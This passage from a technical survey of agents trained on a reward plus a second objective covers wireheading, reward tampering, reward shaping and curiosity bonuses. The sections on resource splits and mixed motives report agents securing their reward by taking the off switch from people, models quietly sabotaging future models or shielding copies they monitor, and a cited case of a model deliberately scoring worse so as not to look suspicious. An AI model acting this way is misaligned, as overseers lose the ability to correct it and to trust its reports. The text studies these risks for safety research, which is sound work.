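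The goal-seeking agent gets a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. If faking the observation would take one step and reaching the goal honestly would take ten, a 1 in 512 chance that the box works is enough to make it worth trying. The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it makes the box output something easy to predict, such as endless zeros.

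Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible, has no lasting use for the box. It wrote the box's program, so the output teaches it nothing about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this type of agent may be the best suited for artificial general intelligence. That goes too far, since their argument shows that the agent stays interested in the world but gives no reason to expect it to treat people well. They don't prove all their results, so they call them "statements" supported by "arguments".

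To use the box, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeker has to change only its reward and can leave its observations intact. An agent that wants both its reward and W can therefore set its reward to the maximum and still see the world well enough to pursue W.

Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by storing their code in the environment, which can rewrite it. In the simplest case, the only alternative to the agent's original code is a "simpleton" program that always sets the box to output 0. A reward-seeker that uses the box well gets 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau suggest, when discussing the goal-seeker, that an agent might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats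 or negotiating. A reward-seeker could use the same methods.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

All three agents that use the box have utility functions defined on what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes defining utility on the world instead. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness. A device that showed him happy dogs would not help, because he would know that its images gave him no information about the real ones.

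He tests the idea on a small artificial world with three on-off variables, which run through a cycle of seven configurations. At each step there is a 1% chance that the pattern breaks. The agent can see two of the variables, and its utility is 1 when it correctly names the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which serves as the delusion box. Once it has learned how the world works, it chooses not to overwrite its observations. If it did, it would miss the breaks in the pattern, and its model predicts that its guesses would get worse.

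The agent in this example avoids delusion because it needs information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned the world perfectly would no longer place a higher value on continued observation. It would still gain nothing from deluding itself, since false observations would not change the variable it cares about, but it would have no reason to avoid delusion if delusion served another term in its utility function.

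Under the proposal, the designer must also specify in advance what the agent should look for in a model it has not yet learned. An instruction such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent can match John Smith and his health to something in its model. Hibbard thinks this is feasible for agents that act in the physical world, but he shows it only by example. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* plays down this requirement because an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways than wireheading. For instance, somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

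If the utility function depends on what people value, the agent can exploit a different loophole by changing what they value. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes evaluating outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. The agent would then gain nothing by making people easier to please, provided that it cannot influence the values used in the evaluation.

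### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to design an agent whose designer doesn't have to write a utility function. The agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, which it tries to maximise. They prove that with this change alone, the agent's estimate of an outcome's utility, after it takes the reward into account, always equals the reward, so the agent behaves exactly like a reward-seeker.

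One example is a chess program that considers two theories of what its owner wants. It assigns probability 2/3 to the theory that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the theory that losing is worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both. The program can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to report +1. If it treats this report as accurate, a reward of +1 after a loss is possible only under the less likely theory. It therefore expects to become certain that its owner wanted it to lose, and values this plan at 1.

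The solution is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent has one set of beliefs about what its sensor will report and another about which utility functions are likely. It may take an action only if both sets of beliefs assign the same probabilities to rewards in every state that might result. After a loss, the program's beliefs about its owner imply a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. Tampering would make +1 certain, so the constraint rules it out. Losing without tampering is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program no longer has an incentive to lose.

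Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the reward drops out of the calculation, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its current beliefs about the true utility function. The agent can still learn from what it sees, because the constraint applies only to what it expects to see. In their analogy, deciding to look for milk in the fridge should not change your estimate of whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. The method's main attraction is that the designer does not need to list which actions count as tampering.

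The theorem assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree wherever nobody has tampered with the sensor, and that at least one action satisfies the constraint. How to build a realistic agent that meets the first condition remains an open problem. The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter also assume that tampering happens only on purpose, because the constraint does not rule out every case. For example, if the expected reward is 0 anyway, an action that fixes the sensor at 0 satisfies the constraint.

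A small simulation had 20 states, 10 possible utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. The ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported 3. Under most settings, only states with an accurate sensor passed the constrained agent's test.

One of the candidate utility functions may assign value to the number that the sensor reports. Any observation will fit this candidate, so evidence can never refute it. An agent that is unsure which candidate is right maximises their probability-weighted average, which is a composite utility function with the reward signal as one term. Everitt and Hutter hope that the signal's weight would be too small to matter.

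### Dividing resources between the signal and W

The size of that weight matters less than one might expect if the reward has an upper limit. The following model is purely illustrative. An agent spends a share x of its resources on securing its reward channel and the remaining 1 − x on W. Its utility is

U = 1 − exp(−kx) + λ(1 − x).

Here R = 1 − exp(−kx) is the probability that the agent keeps its full reward of 1, and k measures how cheap security is. With k = 10, each further tenth of the agent's resources removes 63% of the remaining risk. At the best split, a little more security adds as much utility as a little more W, so k exp(−kx) = λ. Solving for x gives

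x = ln(k/λ)/k.

| λ | Security, k = 10 | Left for W, k = 10 | Security, k = 100 | Left for W, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 77% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 54% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 31% | 9% | 91% |

In the second row, the whole of W is worth only a tenth as much as the reward, yet the agent spends more than half of its resources on W when k = 10 and nearly all of them when k = 100. Further spending on security soon yields little because little risk remains. If λ is at least k, the agent spends nothing on security, and if λ is at most k exp(−k), which is about 0.00045 for k = 10, it spends all of its resources on it. The formula applies only between these two limits.

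If the agent has a hundred times as many resources while the threats to its reward stay the same, then with k = 10 and λ = 0.1 it still needs only 0.46 of its original stock for security. That is now less than half a percent of what it has, and the rest goes to W. What the agent does with the world therefore depends almost entirely on W, even though someone who watched it while it was weak might have described it as mainly interested in its reward.

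This outcome depends on security requiring few resources, and several changes to the model would make the agent keep spending on it. The threats might grow with the agent's resources, for example because people try harder to stop it. The risk might also fall more slowly as the agent spends more on security. If the probability of keeping the reward is kx/(1 + kx) instead, the agent with k = 10 and λ = 0.1 spends 90% of its resources on security rather than 46%. The agent also spends more on security if the reward is worth more in total. Multiplying R by 100, perhaps because the agent expects to collect the reward for a long time, raises the share from 23% to 69% at λ = 1, as long as W does not also grow.

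An agent can also reach a point where it has nothing more to gain from W. Once the robot has watered every plant, the best use of its spare resources is to reduce a tiny risk to its reward a little further. A pure reward-seeker (λ = 0) is in this position from the start, so it might never stop adding defences even though its reward is bounded.

People may fare badly under any of these splits. An agent could protect its reward signal with few resources by taking the off switch away from people, and it would have this reason to do so even if W included their welfare.

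### Reward range and survival

The model assumes that an agent gets 1 if it keeps its reward channel and 0 if it loses it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show how much the choice of these values matters. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as the probability that there is no next observation because the agent has died. They then prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though no one explicitly assigned a reward to death.

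If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided some other action has a value other than zero. If every reward is negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result about adding constants, which covers only a constant added once per outcome. Suppose the robot can either stop now or run for ten more steps at 0.6 points each.

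| Change to the rewards | Run for ten steps | Stop now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 for each step the robot runs | −4 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 for each of the ten steps, running or not | −4 | −10 |
| Subtract 10 from each whole outcome | −4 | −10 |

Only the change in the second row makes the robot prefer to stop. In the usual theory of reinforcement learning, a dead agent still receives a reward at every step, so a shift changes the rewards after death too, as in the third row. Martin and colleagues get their result because the value of death stays at 0 when all the other values shift.

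Ring and Orseau's survival result depends on the same choice of reward range. They used rewards from 0 to 1, and the simpleton program received 0. If rewards ranged from −1 to 0, the simpleton's 0 would be the best possible reward, and the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

Adding a second term can change whether an agent prefers to keep running. After the shift, the robot earns −0.4 per step. If running also lets it water plants worth λW = 0.5 per step, its total is 0.1 per step, and it prefers to keep running. But W depends on the state of the world, so it does not fall to 0 when the robot stops. If somebody else would water the plants just as well, the robot's survival adds nothing to W, and it prefers to stop. The reward term can thus give an agent a reason to exist for its own sake, whereas W gives it a reason only to the extent that its existence increases W.

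A learning agent may also misjudge the danger. AIXI never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that there was no risk. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated probability of dying on the course of action it follows tends to zero, whatever the true probability is. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. In the resource model, such an agent would gradually come to devote too few resources to security.

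Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a risk in itself and that designing a safe way for it to die would be a considerable challenge. (A related idea, paying an agent so that it does not mind a shutdown button, belongs to "Compensation terms for shutdown".)

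### Mixed motives produced by training

Theorists specified the utility functions of the agents described so far. A trained model's motives instead result from training, and many combinations of motives can earn the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three groups of agents: those that seek reward or something close to it, schemers with a long-term aim, and kludges, their name for a patchwork of narrower motives.

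Agents with different mixtures can behave alike in training. Suppose that in every training task the best action earns R = 1 and no other action earns more than 0.8, while W can be anything from 0 to 1. Every agent with a λ between −0.2 and 0.2 then picks the best-rewarded action. Its behavior in training therefore doesn't show whether it likes W, dislikes it or doesn't care about it, or what W is about. When two actions earn the same reward, or when there is no reward at all, λW alone determines the agent's choice.

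Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several motives that count as seeking reward or something close to it. An AI might want reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. It might want a high return for its present action only, where the return is the sum of discounted rewards from that action onwards. Or it might want to be the system used after training, whether or not this requires reward. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the episode's reward and each action's return are the same number, so training can't separate the first two motives.

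These motives lead to different behaviour in what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control of its own training process inside a sealed container and watch what it does. They might also ask it to monitor a copy of itself.

| What the AI wants | In an honest test | As a monitor of its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the episode | Sets its reward to the maximum | Reports misbehaviour if it expects a reward for doing so |
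| Influence in deployment | Behaves well, to avoid removal | May stay silent, in case developers withdraw both copies |
| Long-term power | Behaves well, to keep its cover | May protect the copy |

The table describes ideal cases. A real model may not believe the offer, and one that developers have trained against such tests may learn to distrust them. Redwood Research's main worry is that developers who discover a reward-seeker will probably keep training until the signs disappear, which may leave them with an AI that seeks influence or hides its goals.

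Redwood Research expects real AIs to have mixed motives, and considers one that mostly seeks reward but gives a small weight to some ambitious long-term goal. The small weight should hardly affect an honest test, because the immediate reward is large. It could substantially affect whether the AI quietly sabotages future models, since the AI may find ways to do so while giving up almost no reward. Likewise, in the numerical example, a small λ doesn't change the agent's choice when 0.2 units of reward are at stake, but determines it when no reward is at stake.

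The AI's behaviour also depends on how it treats the possibility that it is no longer in training. Redwood Research distinguishes AIs that always act as if they were in training from AIs that weight their desire for reward by the probability that they are. The second kind has the utility function U = pR + λW, where p is that probability. With λ = 0.05, it gives up a unit of reward for a unit of W when p is below 5%. Training favours the first kind, because the second sometimes makes less effort when it wrongly believes that it has been deployed. But this pressure may be weak if a model is never as confident during training that it has been deployed as it is after deployment.

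If W is a concern for doing good work, the AI may become a more honest monitor or a better safety researcher once it stops thinking about its grader. Redwood Research describes this possibility but also gives two reasons for pessimism. The first is that an AI that has been deployed and can gain little more influence in the near term has mostly satisfied its main desire, so its behavior may start to depend on a formerly minor interest in long-term influence, much as it comes to depend on W in the resource model once the reward is safe. The second is that an AI that reflects on what it wants may come to favor its long-term goals, because they give it a reason to shape its future motives, while a desire for immediate reward does not. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has observed AIs in that condition, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that such AIs will arise at all.

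### Evidence of reward-seeking and the replies

The best evidence that current models respond to the reward process itself comes from Højmark and colleagues. In their experiment with broken promises, a late version of o3 was far more sensitive than an early one to what it believed the grader rewarded. To check whether the late version had simply become better at following whatever its new training documents described, the researchers tested harmless preferences, such as one style of quotation mark over another, on 14 coding evaluations. The tendency to side with the grader grew, but when the documents set two other authorities against each other, the preference between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

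They also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that somebody else had trained to cheat on tests. Changing beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. Learning to exploit a faulty reward thus seems to go with caring more about the grader in general. (How several rewards in one sum create such exploits is a matter for "Training language models on several rewards at once".)

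Some models also write about their graders in their reasoning. Two versions of o3 did so in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to provoke it. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic about a Claude model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some of its score to avoid an overseer's suspicion, which fits a desire for influence at least as well as a desire for reward.

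Turner's argument that rewarded models need not want reward is still the main reply. *Scheming AIs* (2023) accepts it and treats the idea that training produces reward-seekers as a substantive hypothesis, though one that deserves some priority because training selects for highly rewarded actions. It adds that "reward" can mean several things. One model might want to manipulate a sensor, another to impress a human judge and another to change a number in a database, and each would behave differently once achieving one of these goals no longer achieved the others.

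Højmark and colleagues include part of this reply in their definition. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, so a model that merely has well-rewarded habits doesn't count. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation. A model may think about graders when a task resembles its training and behave differently in ordinary conversation.

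The data do not rule out that the grader is one influence among many in a kludge. The broken promises show whether a model follows the grader or the developers when the two conflict, but only at one level of stakes. To estimate λ, researchers would have to vary how much reward the model must give up and find the point at which its choice changes. They would also need tasks on which the options earn equal reward, because a small second term has its largest effect there.

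## Rewards for intermediate steps and for novelty

A small second term has its largest effect when the options earn equal reward. This is often the case at the start of training, because many tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds. Suppose the cleaning robot is rewarded only for reaching a bin 20 moves away, and each move has to be one particular choice out of four. A robot that moves at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Every other attempt earns 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking them. Designers therefore add a term that rewards something the robot can achieve sooner, either progress, such as getting closer to the bin, or novelty, such as entering a room for the first time.

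The designer who rewarded the robot for a standing table cared about the table, but here the designer adds W only to help the agent learn to earn R. Ideally, W would speed up learning without changing what the agent finally does.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal, not for reaching it. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), it learned to ride in circles and could collect reward indefinitely without arriving. Any closed loop takes the bicycle away from the goal as much as towards it, so a loop can yield net reward only if moving away is penalized less than moving closer is rewarded. Marklund, Infanger and Van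 Roy also mention a similar failure in a boat-racing game from 2016, where the agent got points for hitting targets along the course and kept circling to hit the same ones instead of finishing the lap.

Two recent bicycle projects deal with such problems by choosing the weights carefully. *CycleRL* (2026) gives a fixed reward for every time step in which the bicycle stays up, and further rewards for keeping to a given speed and heading. An agent could collect the first reward by standing still, so the other two have larger weights. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) instead favors standing still once the robot reaches the goal, giving more reward per step there than for the best possible driving. Episodes have a fixed length, so a robot that arrives sooner receives the higher reward for more steps. If standing at the goal gave 3 points per step and driving gave 2, arriving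 100 steps earlier would add 100 points. If the two rewards were swapped, the robot would score highest by delaying its arrival.

The racing robot discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value. When the robot is far from the goal, it therefore learns mainly from another reward that it receives all along the track.

### Potential-based shaping

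In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a type of bonus that can't make a loop profitable. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the bin. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. To see what this does, add up the discounted bonuses along a path that starts in s₀:

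[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so the total bonus approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever path the agent takes. The bonus therefore changes every policy's expected total from a given starting state by the same constant. As with a constant added once per outcome, the ranking of policies stays the same, so the optimal policies do too.

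Suppose the robot starts two metres from the bin, moves one metre per step and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. It gets 10 points for reaching the bin, which ends the episode. A plain bonus gives 1 point for each metre the robot moves closer and subtracts nothing when it moves away. The potential-based bonus uses the negative of the distance to the bin, in metres, as its potential.

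| Policy | Task reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the bin | 9.90 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Roll back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 2.00 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

With the plain bonus, a robot that rolls back and forth between two metres and one metre totals 50.25, while one that drives to the bin totals only 11.89. With the potential-based bonus, the totals are 2.00 and 11.90. Rolling forward gains 1.01 and rolling back loses 0.98, so each round trip gives a small net gain. But standing still also gains 0.02 per step, and over time all three policies collect exactly the same bonus.

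The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but without it, an agent that gains 100 points of potential now and loses them 100 steps later has a net gain of 63 points, because it discounts the loss. If episodes can end, the final state also needs a potential of zero, as the bin has here. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) gives the agent a reason to finish wherever the potential is highest.

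Multiplying a potential Φ by any constant λ gives another potential, so the weight on such a bonus can take any value without changing which policies are best. Even reversing its sign would leave the best policies unchanged, though it could make learning much slower. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards allows for this case, since the bonus has the same expected total under every policy.

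The bonus speeds up learning. The robot gets 1.01 points for its first correct move, so it doesn't have to reach the bin by chance before it gets any reward. For several common learning algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as using Φ as the agent's initial estimate of how good each state is. The ideal potential is therefore the value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible from then on. A designer who knew the value function would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice potentials are guesses. A bad guess wastes training time but doesn't change the task.

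Slides from a course at Brown University (2024) explain the intuition that, without discounting, the bonuses must add up to zero around every cycle. A generalisation of this condition is sufficient to preserve the best policy, and it is also necessary, because any bonus of another form changes the best policy in some task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

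A bonus that fails the condition can still be harmless in a particular task, which is what the designers of the two recent bicycles rely on. A designer can also cap the bonus. The search agents described earlier get at most 0.25 per attempt for finding the right documents, so they can't multiply the bonus by going round in circles. (Bonuses for brevity or correct formatting come up in "Training language models on several rewards at once".)

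### Means treated as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who also wrote *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when a reward function treats a state's value as though it were reward. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are a means to something else. Their proxy reward is

(1 − β)r + βV\*,

where r is the true reward, V\* is the value function and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. This is a composite utility function whose additional objective is being in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step, without discounting, so V\* here measures how good each state is relative to the others.

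Their main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Each time the agent tries to move, it has only a small probability ε of getting to the next state.
- In the instrumental state, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on.
- In the terminal state, the reward is a large number M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

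With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always tries to move takes 102 steps on average to complete a cycle, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 99 per cycle, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible average. An agent that settles in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 5 in the instrumental state. A full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this proxy therefore stops one step short of the goal and stays there. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state would have the same result.

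Even slight conflation is enough to produce such an error. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the terminal state has a value of about 99.0. The instrumental state has a value of about 97.1 because that state is only one step from the big payoff. The table shows the effect of mixing a little of this value into the reward.

| β | Proxy per step, staying in the instrumental state | Proxy per step, full cycle | Agent's choice | True reward per step |
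|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.97 | Cycle | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 | Cycle | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | Stay | −1 |
| 0.06 | 4.88 | 1.03 | Stay | −1 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens at any degree of conflation if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof, in an extended version of the paper, uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². With 1% conflation (β = 0.01), that means an ε below about 0.003 and an M above 90,000. These conditions are stricter than necessary. At β = 0.03, the proof requires an M above 10,000, but in the table an M of 100 is enough.

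Raising the terminal goal's reward, M, above 505 solves the problem if the proxy reward for the instrumental state stays at 5. Under conflation, however, that proxy reward grows with M, because the value of the instrumental state does. With ε = 0.01 and a very large M, just over 1% conflation is enough to trap the agent. The racing bicycle avoids this problem because it can stay at its goal and keep collecting reward at the higher rate, whereas no policy in the three-state example can spend more than about 1% of its time at the goal.

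#### How preference learning produces the mixture

Designers sometimes write rewards for intermediate steps by hand, but Marklund and colleagues focus on rewards learned from people's choices. Researchers usually show a person two short stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function on the assumption that people compare the total reward within each stretch. But people also consider where each stretch leads. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, despite disliking the taste. An assistant that learns that vegetables are rewarding in themselves will cook dinners the person doesn't want.

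In the paper's model, a person judges a stretch of behaviour by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in. If every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the reward in that state cancels out, and the person's choice depends only on which next state has the higher value. The fitting method has no term for value, so it counts the whole difference as reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward is V\* plus a constant, which amounts to β = 1. Longer stretches produce a mixture of reward and value.

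At β = 1, the agent in the three-state example settles in the instrumental state whenever ε is below 1 and M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. So when the reward comes entirely from comparisons of this kind, the payoff does not have to be huge or rare for the failure to occur.

A 2018 study trained agents to play Atari video games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

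#### Why the form of the bonus matters

The term βV\* is not a potential-based bonus because the agent receives it at every step it spends in a state. A potential-based bonus built from the same values would reward only changes in value. In the example without discounting, the agent would get about 97.1 for entering the instrumental state, another 2.0 for moving to the terminal state, and −99.0 for returning to the common state, which adds up to zero. Staying in a state would give no bonus. The full cycle would therefore still average 0.97, and staying in the instrumental state would still average −1, as under the true reward.

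This also explains a result that Marklund and colleagues contrast with their own. In 2024, Knox and colleagues showed that using the optimal advantage as the proxy reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The optimal advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the best action available in that state. Apart from a constant, it equals the true reward plus the expected change in value, so it is the true reward with a potential-based bonus. Agents trained on approximations of the advantage still did poorly in a set of episodic tasks. The guarantee holds only when the bonus has exactly the potential-based form, which is seldom true of learned rewards.

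#### How far the result reaches

Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their three-state example. They identify two features of the example that lead to the result. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Others have a high value and are easy to revisit, but their reward is well below average. Marklund and colleagues expect problems in more complex environments with both features, but leave a general theorem and experiments to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V\*.

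Their hypothetical example of a practical risk is an AI therapist that treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts would probably give reward for each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the best policy might be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on another instrumental goal. Similarly, if an agent whose task is to shut itself down gets reward for steps towards shutdown, it may do best by repeating those steps and never finishing.

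The Atari agents' behavior suggests conflation, but the study wasn't designed to measure it. The mechanism is simple enough to take seriously wherever an agent can return to the same intermediate state many times. A chatbot that gives one answer and stops can't do that, so the risk is greater for agents that work on long tasks or hold long conversations.

### When paying for means works better

Rewarding only the final goal can also be a mistake, because real agents have limited time to learn. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues ran simulations that measured an agent's success only by how much food it ate. The agent lived on a small grid with two boxes, whose positions varied between environments. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. The researchers tested 54,000 reward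 functions to find the one that led the agent to eat the most over a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

The best reward function gave a reward of between 0.3 and 0.7 for eating and between 0.1 and 0.2 for opening a box. Agents with this function ate more than agents with the best function that rewarded only eating. Rewarding box opening also clearly helped in a second version, where no food appeared until halfway through a lifetime of 20,000 steps. Agents rewarded for opening boxes spent the first half learning to get to them and were ready when the food appeared.

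Some other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, but then it didn't take the time to eat. The right balance depended on the environment and the learning algorithm. The researchers found it by exhaustive search, scoring every candidate by the true measure of success, but a designer who can't measure success that easily has to guess the balance.

### Bonuses for novelty

Unlike a progress bonus, a novelty bonus doesn't require the designer to know roughly where the goal is. The agent maximises R + λW, where R is the extrinsic reward from the task and W is an intrinsic reward that the agent generates itself. In some versions, W is larger for states the agent has seldom visited. In others, usually called curiosity, the agent trains a network to predict what it will observe next, and W is the size of the prediction error. Once the agent has learned to predict a part of its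 environment, W shrinks there and the agent moves on to other parts.

Because novelty bonuses fade, they can be expected to be less dangerous than a plain bonus for progress. The bicycle agent earned as much for its thousandth circle as for its first, but a corridor no longer surprises the robot after a thousand crossings. In a finite and predictable world, W would eventually shrink to almost nothing, leaving the agent with R.

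Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone, without R, in 54 environments, 48 of which were Atari games. The agents scored more game points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented the screen. In *Breakout*, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated with each hit, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. Although the agents received no signal that a game had ended, they also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, which they already knew well.

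Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging games so that curiosity leads players towards points. Where they have not done so, curious agents can score below random play, as they did in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*.

#### The noisy television

Curiosity fails when something stays unpredictable forever. *Mega-Reward* (2019) explains that an agent that seeks novelty will find a television showing random noise endlessly interesting. The agent may also control the source of randomness. Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent operate it, to show that such an agent can keep rewarding itself without making progress.

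The blogger act65, in *Goal Hijacking*, sets out when an agent will abandon its task for a stream of this kind. Suppose reaching the goal pays G once, after T steps, and ends the episode, while the television yields an intrinsic reward of b at every step. If we ignore any novelty on the way to the goal, the agent prefers the television whenever

λb/(1 − γ) > γᵀG.

Suppose the television shows one of 100 pictures at random. Even an agent that knows the odds is surprised by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, at every step. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.01, watching forever has a discounted value of 4.6, while a goal worth 1 point that is 50 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.61. For the agent to prefer the goal, λ would have to be below 0.0013, or below about 0.000014 if the goal were 500 steps away. The designer usually doesn't know how far away the goal is, so a weight small enough to be safe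 in every case may be too small to help the agent explore.

One of act65's remedies is to shrink the bonus each time the agent returns to a state, so that the bonus eventually runs out. This works when the agent keeps revisiting a limited number of states, but not when the world is so large that the agent can always find somewhere new. Such a world is act65's main example of how an agent can neglect its task even when the bonus works as intended.

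*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration despite such distractions as an open problem. Its solution is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. The agent gets no reward for watching the random pictures because it can't get better at predicting them, but it is rewarded for exploring an unfamiliar, learnable room until it has learned it.

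#### Mixed results on Atari games

Early experiments suggested that novelty bonuses were a clear improvement. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) compared them with three other exploration methods on 14 Atari games, and the bonuses did best on 7 on a measure of learning speed. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) added a bonus for rarely visited states and reported quick progress on several games that are hard to explore. The improvement was largest in *Venture* and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to get through a series of rooms full of traps.

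Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) then ran a more controlled comparison in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They gave every agent the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, and varied only the bonus. The recently developed bonuses did not significantly improve performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on the seven games that researchers regard as hard to explore. In easier games, bonuses sometimes lowered the score, and could leave an agent worse off than one that explored only by taking occasional random actions.

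These findings need not contradict the earlier ones, because a bonus may add less to a stronger algorithm than to a weak one. But they show that a gain over one baseline is poor evidence that the bonus will help elsewhere. We would expect the harm in easy games from the formula R + λW, because when an agent can already find the reward without help, seeking novelty leaves it less time to score points.

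A single weight is therefore unlikely to suit every game, and researchers often have little basis for choosing one. Still, when Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward with an untuned weight of 0.01 to the score in five Atari games where points are rare, performance improved in four.

Chen and colleagues (2022) instead use a constraint to adjust the weight during training, as described in "Priorities and constraints in place of a weighted sum". act65 suggests maximising the extrinsic reward under a different constraint, a limit on the KL divergence from a policy trained without a bonus. This would limit how much curiosity could distract the agent in an easy game. In a hard game, though, a tight limit could keep the agent close to a policy that never found any reward.

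## Training language models on several rewards at once

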